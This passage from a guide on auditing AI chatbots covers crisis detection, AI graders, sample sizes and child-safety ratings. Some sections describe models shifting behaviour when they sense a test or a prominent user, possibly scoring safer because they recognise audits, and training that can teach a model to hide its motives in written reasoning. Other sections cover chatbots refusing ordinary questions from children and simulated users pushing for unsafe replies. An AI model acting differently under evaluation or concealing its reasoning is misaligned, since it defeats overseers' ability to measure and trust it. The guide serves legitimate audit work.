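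The tester then writes scenarios, each describing a user, their problem and what they want from the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or asking for help with something risky, to make 30 user profiles. An AI model played each user, with instructions to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It had three conversations per profile with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810.

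Each conversation could last up to ten exchanges. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. A tester who sends one alarming message and reads one reply would miss this. The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users, who received safer replies. In a test of the example chatbot, simulating healthy users would also show how often the filter raises false alarms.

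Testers repeat conversations because a chatbot's answers vary, but repeating a scenario doesn't replace writing new ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that three runs of the same profile with the same chatbot usually got similar scores, with a correlation of 0.75. If one chatbot's results were that closely correlated, 90 conversations from 30 profiles would carry about as much information as 36 unrelated ones. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a research review, describes an earlier study that asked three chatbots 30 questions 100 times each. The resulting 9,000 replies measure very precisely how the chatbots answer those 30 questions, but they don't cover any others.

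Fake crises can also delay help for real ones. The example company's reviewers handle about 110,000 flags a week, or roughly 650 an hour. A tester who sent 1,000 suicidal messages at once would put an hour and a half of work ahead of real users in the queue. Spread over two weeks, the same messages would add only about 0.5% to the reviewers' workload.

For each conversation, the tester should save the full text, the date and time, the type of account and any version number the app displays. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version tested. Abraham and Bucknall note that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months.

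### Grading the replies

A consumer rater can't see which conversations the filter flagged, so they have to judge the chatbot's reply, for example by whether it recognized the danger, asked about it and offered a suitable helpline. An invited auditor can also give the company a list of the test conversations afterwards and ask which ones the filter flagged. The replies and flags may not match, since a chatbot could offer a helpline to everyone who mentions sadness while its filter flags nobody.

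People can grade a few hundred conversations, but larger tests usually need an AI grader, a model that reads each conversation and applies a written scoring guide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked such a grader against clinicians at Spring Health, the mental-health company where most of the researchers work. Three clinicians scored each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The AI grader's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

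The grader looks as good as a clinician on those figures, but it was weaker on the most dangerous replies. The four models tested as graders caught only 77% to 85% of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. If a grader misses a fifth of the chatbot's failures and raises no false alarms, a measured failure rate of 4% means a true rate of 5%. A chatbot that appeared to detect 96% of crises would then actually detect 95%, leaving no margin. People should therefore reread every conversation that the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes.

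Clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard. When two clinicians in this study disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is a good reason to use several clinicians and publish how often they disagreed.

Bentley and colleagues also advise against letting a model grade itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic's models both to play the users and to grade the replies, and an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got the safest score, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is clearly harmful. When OpenAI's GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still lower than the runner-up's original 3.02, but the researchers reported this second test only for Claude, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

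### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot detects at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. The tester sends 100, and the chatbot detects 97. The claim may well be true, but this test doesn't establish it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 91% to 99%. A chatbot with a true detection rate of only 94% would detect 97 or more in about one such test in seven.

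A test with no misses can be smaller. If the filter detected exactly 95% of disclosures, its chance of detecting 59 in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A tester who sees 59 detections and no misses can therefore have 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. This calculation is one-sided, meaning it covers only the possibility that the rate is too low. The example company's criterion uses a two-sided margin of error, which is stricter and would require 72 detections with no misses.

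The 59-conversation test is cheap to run, but good products often fail it. A filter that detects 97% of disclosures comfortably meets the claim, yet it would miss at least one disclosure in five out of six such tests. Larger tests can allow some misses, which makes them fairer to the company without making them easier for a bad filter to pass.

| Test conversations | Most misses allowed for 95% one-sided confidence | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 97% passes |
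|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% |
| 153 | 3 | 32% |
| 300 | 8 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 94% |

The tester has to choose how many conversations to test before starting. Someone who sees a miss in the first 59 and extends the test to 153, then to 300, gives a bad filter several chances to pass.

Detecting rare harms takes far more conversations. If a tester sees no failures in *n* independent conversations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, for example, the chatbot could still be failing in about 3 of every 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because an event that should happen three times on average has about a 5% chance of not happening at all.

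An auditor needs about 300,000 test conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. Yet the example chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, so even at that rate, 100 of them would be harmful.

Software could hold 300,000 conversations, but grading them would be difficult. If the grader raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 conversations, people would have to reread 300 harmless ones. If it also missed a fifth of the harmful replies, the tester would need 375,000 conversations to reach the same conclusion.

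It is more practical to focus on situations where failure is most likely, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did by telling their simulated users to draw out unsafe replies. This can find rare failures with far fewer conversations. However, the resulting failure rate applies to conversations where users push for unsafe replies, so auditors can't use it to estimate how many real users are harmed each week.

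### Why test conversations may not represent real use

These calculations assume that the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, but an outsider doesn't know what real users write. AI-written messages are a doubtful substitute. The UK AI Security Institute collected questions that people used to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and found them much more varied than machine-written ones. An AI model simulating 1,000 users in crisis may therefore produce many versions of a few messages.

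Clinicians have had mixed opinions of simulated users. In the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, they rated 80% of exchanges as broadly plausible or better. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians typically rated the realism of the users' writing 3 out of 5, and some complained that the users repeated themselves. The researchers also told each simulated user how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts, but only 37% of the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness, so a tester who asks for veiled hints may get plain statements.

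The example criterion partly deals with this by counting only the disclosures that two of three clinicians find clear. But a real user may make a clear disclosure in slang, with misspellings, or halfway through a request for help with an essay. Test writers also tend to think of obvious cases, which may make the product look safer than it is. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk but failed systematically in between.

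An auditor with inside access can compare the test messages with a sample of the company's logs. *Beyond Simulations* reports a broadly similar study, which looked at both standard test questions and 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot.

Real conversations can't replace designed tests, though. As Steinhardt pointed out to Krywko, they don't reveal problems that haven't happened yet. If the example company plans to add a voice mode next month, its logs have no voice conversations to sample yet. Sampling also tends to miss rare problems. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of containing one.

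### How a product can behave differently under test

A test can be badly misleading when the product responds to the test itself, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the same limit in a California government laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens.

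The cars' software turned the pollution controls fully on only during official emissions tests. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, after US and California regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. It had sold such cars since the 2009 model year. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number in the United States at about 590,000 and the criminal penalty at $2.8 billion.

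The researchers found the problem by measuring the same cars in a second setting. Better laboratory equipment wouldn't have exposed the fraud, because the cars really were clean in the laboratory.

Volkswagen installed its software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to respond to signs of a test, or to the person asking, without anyone intending it. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, measured how the person asking affects a model's responses. It used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

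The researchers put the user's identity in the background information given to Claude models, then gave the models tasks where the identity should have made no difference. The models predicted how they would act in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests. The researchers used the same items for each identity, about 100 per task.

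With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 percentage points less confident of solving the hard problems. Its grades, out of 10, were 0.11 points lower. The share of borderline requests it reasoned about before answering rose by 10 percentage points, though its refusal rate was about the same. Invented people with the same employers had smaller effects in the same direction.

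Some individuals made much more difference. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers then tried her identity on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. The researchers chose Askell because her effect was among the largest, so other names would probably matter less on average.

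A shift of one or two points is small, but it could let a filter that detects 94% of crises pass the 95% threshold. It is unknown whether this happens in crisis conversations, because Zhong and colleagues didn't test them and mostly measured what models reported about themselves. Some of the more objective tasks in their pilot showed no effect. The finding is a reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that existing safety scores are wrong.

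Political tests have a similar problem. Standard questionnaires usually place leading models on the left, but in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that models partly adapted their answers to the person they assumed was asking.

Auditors can't easily tell from a conversation whether a model has recognised a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised their audit. But Apollo Research had already said it couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model in that study, showed low deception rates in tests partly because it recognised them (Fortune, 2025). In the Transluce study, the newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in under 3% of their written reasoning, yet their behaviour still changed.

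### Countermeasures and their limits

A week after accusing Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told carmakers that it would add tests designed to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). An AI tester can similarly run the same scenarios from accounts the company knows about and accounts it doesn't. Suppose the chatbot detects 291 of 300 crises (97%) from the known accounts but only 270 of 300 (90%) from the others. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance with 300 conversations of each kind, but it could easily be with only 50.

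Unannounced accounts don't guarantee a natural test, because the messages may seem artificial. Using such accounts may also break the company's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. A tester who asks permission first alerts the company to the test.

Secret test items don't stay secret for long, because the company has a copy of every message a tester sends to its chatbot. Testers therefore need to rotate their items, which makes it harder to tell whether a change in the score came from the product or the new items. One compromise is to keep some items from the previous round and replace the rest. Abraham and Bucknall expect rotation and secrecy to reduce gaming but not to eliminate it.

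Testers can retest a product after every update only if they know when updates happen, and companies don't always announce them. Only two of the nine developers specifically flagged safety-related changes in their release notes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected unannounced changes, found by checking 189 model services hourly for more than four months. The researchers could not confirm most of them, so the true number could be higher or lower.

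Statistical checks can help a tester decide when to retest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. Even a slight change to the model can upset that balance, so the tester sends the same prompts again later and compares the answers. The researchers tried the method on 131 services and estimate that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. It doesn't identify what changed, which could be a dangerous new filter setting or a harmless repair. It also relies on a setting that reduces randomness, and consumer apps usually don't offer that setting.

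A tester may also want to know whether customers are getting the model the company claims to use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider could advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, deliberately or by mistake. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check that sends 200 requests and calculates how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few that stand out.

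In trials where a substitute model answered 10% of requests, this check had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of models and test conditions. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 7% of the time. But in one of the other three combinations, it never detected the substitute, which was an older version of the same model.

The check also requires a copy of the advertised model's parameters, so it works only for models that anyone can download. For closed models, Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the model in its safety report is the one customers receive. An outside tester can record how the chatbot behaved on a given day, but must rely on the company to say which model, filters and instructions produced that behaviour.

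## Testing an AI product for risks to children

Testing a chatbot for risks to children starts with the same steps as testing it for adults. But a good reply to an adult may be a bad one for a child, and nobody outside the company knows which users are children. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* reports that 37% of tweens and teens have turned to AI to talk about their feelings or personal troubles.

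### What is different about children

Child-safety testers usually look for sexual content, language that encourages emotional dependence, and replies that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. All of these can harm adults too, but a romantic role-play that an adult may choose to have with a chatbot is a serious failure when the user is 13. A request for a strict diet also calls for more caution when it comes from a child.

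A chatbot should usually encourage a child in trouble to tell a parent, but sometimes a parent is the cause. Testers should therefore include a case in which a teenager says that her father is violent, and check whether the chatbot suggests telling a teacher or doctor instead. An automatic alert to her father could make things worse.

Some harms build up too slowly to show in a single conversation. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance, and the standard treatment teaches them to manage without it. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* points out that a chatbot offering unlimited reassurance does the opposite. If a teenager asks every night whether she locked the door, each soothing answer looks kind, so a tester who graded the answers one at a time would pass them all.

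Emotional dependence is similar. A tester can count how often a chatbot talks like a friend, but can't tell from the transcripts whether real teenagers are seeing less of their friends. Researchers have to ask the teenagers, preferably more than once. In 2025 OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT, and the heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. All the participants were adults, and the result may only mean that lonely people use chatbots more.

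Surveys can also compare products. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) argues for measuring the harms that teenagers experience on each platform. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the communication researcher Jeff Hancock both support this, although they disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. The same approach could work for chatbots without the companies' help, though teenagers may not recognise a harm or know which product caused it.

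### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to set standards for AI products that children use, test the products and publish the results. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but it says they have no control over its findings.

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how researchers list the features that need testing and write a plan for each product with help from specialists in subjects such as child development and mental health. The researchers then pose as teenagers, some curious, some vulnerable and some deliberately provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to children, with the protections for young users turned on. They often repeat a prompt because the answer can change.

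The institute grades each product on eight principles. Three of them are keeping children safe, supporting human connection and using data responsibly. Within the safety principle it also tests for "Red Line" harms, which can be extreme and irreversible. There are currently five:

- facilitating suicide or self-harm
- facilitating sexual exploitation or grooming
- facilitating access to dangerous substances
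- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality, such as delusions
- facilitating disordered eating

For each harm they find, the researchers judge how bad the consequences would be and how likely it is to happen. They rate a severe harm as High risk even if it is unlikely, and as Unacceptable if it is any more likely. The overall rating isn't an average, so a chatbot's good performance on schoolwork doesn't offset mishandling suicidal teenagers.

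The institute currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, the same figure that the example company advertises. A product can meet this minimum and still miss one clear disclosure in 20. The institute says clinical guidance and expert advice inform its thresholds, and that it values vigilance over precision because a miss can be fatal. Choosing 95% rather than, say, 98% is still a judgement, and the institute may change the figure as evidence develops.

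People do most of the testing now. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* explains that the institute turns methods into automated tests once its experts have validated them, with help from the testing groups Transluce and Humane Intelligence. It also plans to publish open-source tests that developers can run themselves. These tests would help a small company find problems before launch, but the institute would still need secret questions for its own ratings.

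The institute asks companies for information before it starts testing, and finishes the assessment whether or not they reply. Companies choose what internal data, if any, to share. Nothing in the institute's published assessments suggests that it has had access to a large chatbot's usage logs or crisis flags. It ends its report on ChatGPT for Teens by asking OpenAI for datasets, early access to products and the results of internal safety assessments, which suggests that it did not already have them.

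### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of filters, hidden instructions and features, not a separate model, and OpenAI turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. The institute had already been testing ChatGPT that summer, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. The tests used both free and paid accounts, some of them linked to a parent's account.

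For the crisis tests, three psychiatrists read 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply offered.

| What the reply did (201 prompts) | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
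| Gave any resource (a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is less likely to be chance, but the institute acknowledges that the model itself may have changed over the summer, so teen mode may not be the cause. Sampling error can't explain why both scores were about 20 points below the 95% threshold. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five Red Lines: suicide and self-harm, impaired reality, and disordered eating.

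If ChatGPT told a girl to wake her mother immediately but didn't mention a hotline, doctor or other service, the institute counted the reply as a miss. OpenAI's filter may have flagged conversations even when the reply named no resource. The 74% therefore measures what teenagers were told, and it could be quite different from the share of crises that OpenAI's systems detected.

ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused every romantic or sexual role-play that testers explicitly requested. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice to be sound. But it had almost stopped asking questions such as whether the teenager was safe right now. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question fell from virtually all before the launch to 13% afterwards. Its replies also became shorter but harder to read, as their reading level rose from roughly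 eighth grade to tenth grade. It gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that didn't warrant them.

The institute's most alarming finding was about alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Older accounts, which had weeks of such conversations, produced four alerts in all. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

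OpenAI gave the institute another explanation, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the bulk of the testing may have finished before then. This would also explain why the older accounts, which had been linked for longer, produced alerts. However, the institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, though it didn't say how many. If there were ten, OpenAI's explanation looks weak, but if there were two, the test provides little evidence about alerts on accounts that have finished linking. In either case, a parent who assumes that alerts work as soon as an account is linked could miss one.

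The testers and OpenAI also disagree about age detection. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp, including statements that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never switched the accounts to teen mode. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that OpenAI says its system deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. The test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after stating her age, but it was too short to show whether the system would have switched the accounts within two weeks.

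OpenAI also told Fried that its own larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the same period. This is consistent with the institute's figures, because the number of hotlines displayed could rise if more teenagers were using ChatGPT, even if each crisis conversation was less likely to include one. OpenAI could settle this by also publishing the number of crisis conversations.

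The institute rated the product an Unacceptable Risk and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The crisis results are good evidence of a weakness, although the institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed. Checking the findings on alerts and age prediction would require a longer test or a review of OpenAI's records.

### AI mental health apps

The institute's first assessment covered apps that offer emotional support. Between January and April 2026, researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five of these apps, using test accounts simulating children aged 8 to 15. Psychiatrists from Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Two of the apps disappeared from app stores during the testing, so the institute rated only the other three.

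Wysa, which people can download themselves, was rated Unacceptable. Testers mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and marks on their knuckles, which together suggest bulimia, but Wysa triggered its crisis procedure only after a tester named a laxative. The institute calls this failure to connect warning signs "missed breadcrumbs". A test that sent each message in a separate conversation would probably not have found the problem.

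Sonar and Alongside, which schools provide, did much better. Sonar uses AI to advise human coaches, who write the messages to students. Alongside has a chatbot that alerts school staff. When testers simulated serious crises, a person called the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Human involvement also helps with the violent-father problem, because a coach can decide that a parent is the wrong person to tell.

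The AI product Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Testers could see this because schools get a dashboard that shows the product's risk labels. No ChatGPT customer gets an equivalent view of every conversation the filter flagged or missed. A school considering a product with a dashboard like this can therefore do a useful part of an audit itself by sending test messages and checking their labels.

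*Some AI mental health apps are harmful for kids, says report* (Malinsky) includes the companies' replies. Alongside said it had already carried out the recommendations. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, said the institute had tested a self-help tool for adults, not the company's separate product for children. Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13, which weakens this defence. The institute also says it didn't study long-term effects, so a school can't use its ratings to judge whether students get better.

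### Other tests and ratings

KORA, a public child-safety benchmark, relies much more on automation. One AI model plays a child and another grades the conversation. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. KORA has since tested complete apps through their real interfaces, with four conversations on each of 26 risks. It also runs 22 checks on things like privacy policies and account settings, comparing a child's account with an adult's.

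KORA publishes its conversations, so anyone can check the grading, and its method makes it easy to compare many products. But it runs only four conversations per risk, so an app that gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of five has a 41% chance of passing all four. The overall score is more reliable than the score for any one risk. The institute's tests are slower and harder to repeat, but they cover things KORA's conversations would miss, such as whether a parent receives an alert.

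A benchmark can also reward a chatbot for refusing questions it should answer. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, a 2026 paper on how child-safety experts evaluate chatbots, criticises existing benchmarks for simulating children unrealistically and for treating refusal as the main safeguard. A 12-year-old who asks an embarrassing question about puberty needs an answer, and if the chatbot refuses, she may find a worse one elsewhere.

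Children also argue back. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, varying the teenager's responses within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back, more than 80% of the chatbots became worse at keeping to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse, with failures rising by 10 to 12 percentage points. Those figures are for chatbots without special instructions about teenage users. The researchers tested the models through APIs, so the results don't show how well each company's own teen mode would perform.

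Safe Online Standards, a scheme for social media and gaming platforms, bases its ratings on company documents instead. The Mental Health Coalition (2026), an advocacy group, launched it in February. Companies voluntarily submit documents about their policies, tools and features, and a panel of experts uses them to award a colour-coded rating. The scheme has about two dozen standards, according to Engadget's *Meta, TikTok and Snap are participating in an online safety ratings system*. The coalition doesn't appear to have published any ratings by December.

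Company documents can cover things testers can't see, such as how staff handle reports of self-harm. But the company decides what to submit, and a document can describe a feature that doesn't work. In June, researchers published *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, which the Social Science Research Council lists as the first independent audit of child-safety tools advertised by Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, the researchers tried 86 features and found that more than half were broken, hard to find or missing. Three of those four platforms belong to companies taking part in Safe Online Standards. The panel should at least try a sample of the features companies describe.

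### Finding out who is a child

The example chatbot has 2 million users, and 10% of them are minors. Its age classifier, which guesses whether a user is under 18, correctly flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

| | Placed in teen mode | Left in adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 minors | 180,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,800,000 adults | 90,000 | 1,710,000 |

The classifier leaves 20,000 minors in adult mode and puts 90,000 adults in teen mode. A third of the people in teen mode are therefore adults. The company's dashboard would show 270,000 teen accounts, which is more than the number of minors who use the chatbot. A manager who looked only at that total could easily think the classifier was catching every minor.

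The company can make the classifier more cautious, but it will then wrongly flag more adults. Suppose a lower threshold catches 97% of minors and wrongly flags 15% of adults. Only 6,000 minors stay in adult mode, but 270,000 adults end up in teen mode, and many of them will complain, leave or have to prove their age. An auditor should ask for both error rates, overall and at each age. A classifier that catches 90% of minors overall might catch nearly every 13-year-old and miss a quarter of the 17-year-olds, or the reverse.

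To measure these errors, the auditor has to know some users' true ages. Complaints are a poor guide because they tend to come from adults in teen mode who want to prove their age, rather than from 15-year-olds who are enjoying the adult version.

The most accurate method is to check identity documents for a random sample of users. The auditor needs around 860 minors to estimate the share the classifier misses, to within about two percentage points. Because only one user in ten is a minor, the auditor would have to check about 8,600 people, and many will refuse. The checks also create a collection of documents that hackers may want to steal. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

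Software that estimates age from a selfie avoids identity documents but is often wrong by two or three years, which makes it nearly useless for telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Recruiting teenagers through their parents exposes far fewer people. But families who volunteer are probably more likely than others to have entered the right birth date, so the classifier will look better than it is. The auditor could ask which teenagers gave a false age and report their results separately.

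A sensible compromise is to have an independent survey firm check the ages. The firm sees each volunteer's proof of age, records only the age and an account code, and deletes the proof. The company supplies the classifier's decision for each code, and the auditor receives a table of totals. The survey firm still learns that the volunteers use the chatbot, which is sensitive information if people discuss suicide with it.

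### What only the company's records show

On the day OpenAI announced its teen mode, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed questions that outsiders couldn't answer: how well OpenAI detects teenagers who gave a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take to arrive, and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI's records should answer the questions about linking and delays directly. Measuring age detection also requires checking users' true ages, and counting missed alerts also requires reviewing conversations that the system didn't flag.

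Court cases are the best public evidence that companies hold such records. Duffy notes that several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their children's suicides. One of the most detailed complaints concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI did not step in.

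OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It has said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the complaint quotes selectively from his conversations. The figures in the complaint remain allegations. Both sides cite counts of flags, messages and referrals, which suggests that an auditor could ask for the same counts for every user under 18. The auditor would also want to know what happened after each flag, and whether anybody noticed when one teenager's flags increased from week to week.

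The length and frequency of use matter for the same reason. Suppose that 2% of the example chatbot's 200,000 minors talk to it for more than three hours a day. An outsider sending test messages could not detect those 4,000 children, but the company could find them with a simple database query. The auditor could then check whether they get more crisis flags than other minors and whether the company's break reminders have any effect. The institute saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens, but it couldn't observe how real teenagers responded to them.

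Companies may also have studied the problem themselves. TikTok told European regulators about a tool that lets teenagers and parents limit daily screen time. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that neither TikTok's risk assessment nor the outside audit considered whether the tool worked. The auditors could have asked TikTok for its own evidence. Internal documents that became public in an American lawsuit reportedly showed that the tool had reduced teenagers' use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

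In January 2026, documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta became public. The state says they show that safety staff objected to letting minors use AI companions capable of romantic conversation, and that Meta's leaders went ahead. Meta says the state chose the documents selectively. An auditor who could read the whole exchange could judge which account is fairer.

Lawsuits reveal this information slowly. Duffy points out that whistleblowers, journalists and court cases took years to reveal the full risks of social media. Lawsuits are also a biased sample, because they begin with a tragedy and the lawyers choose what to quote. They show what kinds of records an auditor should request, but not how often chatbots harm children.

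### The legal obstacle to testing for abuse material

AI image generators can produce sexual images of children. Auditors normally test for a dangerous ability by trying to get the product to show it, but in most countries creating such an image is a crime, even if the tester deletes it immediately. A developer can therefore sell an image generator that no one has directly tested for this ability.

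In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that allows ministers to authorise particular organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. The authorisation can set conditions on how they do the work and handle the results. Other testers remain liable to prosecution, so an ordinary audit firm can't do this work without authorisation. This is a reasonable design, because offenders could exploit an exception that covered anyone who claimed to be testing.

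In the United States, federal law bans producing or possessing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like a real child, and makes no general exception for safety testing. A narrow defence protects someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it doesn't cover making them. American courts have protected some purely fictional images, but a tester can't know in advance what a model will produce. The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute good-faith security researchers applies only to computer-misuse law.

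Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has called on Congress to protect legitimate testers. Until it does, a British authorisation may not be enough for a company that runs its models on American servers.

Auditors can still gather indirect evidence, for example by checking the training data. Child-protection organisations keep lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and software can compare these with a dataset without anyone looking at the pictures. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used this method on LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train several image generators, and child-protection specialists confirmed more than 1,000 matches. The dataset's publisher took it offline. This method finds only images already on the lists, and a model might still combine harmless things it has learned into something illegal.

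An auditor can also test the safeguards without producing images. The company disconnects the image generator and replays requests that its filters blocked in the past, and the auditor counts how many the current filters let through. A lawyer should approve the plan first, because even attempting to create this material can be a crime. The auditor can also check the company's records of blocked requests and its reports to the authorities.

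These methods can show that a company cleaned its data and that its filters catch familiar requests, but not that the model is unable to produce abuse material for someone who gets past the filters. An audit report should state this limit plainly.

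## Checking records, staff and decisions inside the company

An outside tester can show that the example chatbot offered no helpline to a suicidal 15-year-old. An auditor inside the company can also find out whether the filter flagged her message, how long it took a reviewer to see the flag, and who approved the filter. The auditor usually begins with documents and interviews, then reruns some of the company's tests, traces a decision, and compares written policy with daily practice.

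### Documents and written answers

For the one-hour claim, the auditor should request the review procedure, staff rotas, training records, the log of changes to the filter and any complaints about slow reviews. The request should cover every version of the procedure from the past year, because a company that keeps missing its target could add "where practicable" to the procedure a week before the audit.

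Auditors also benefit from having the company confirm in writing the facts that the audit will rely on. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist used for this purpose. Among other things, METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's training had put pressure on a model's written reasoning, since such pressure can teach a model to leave out its real motives. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

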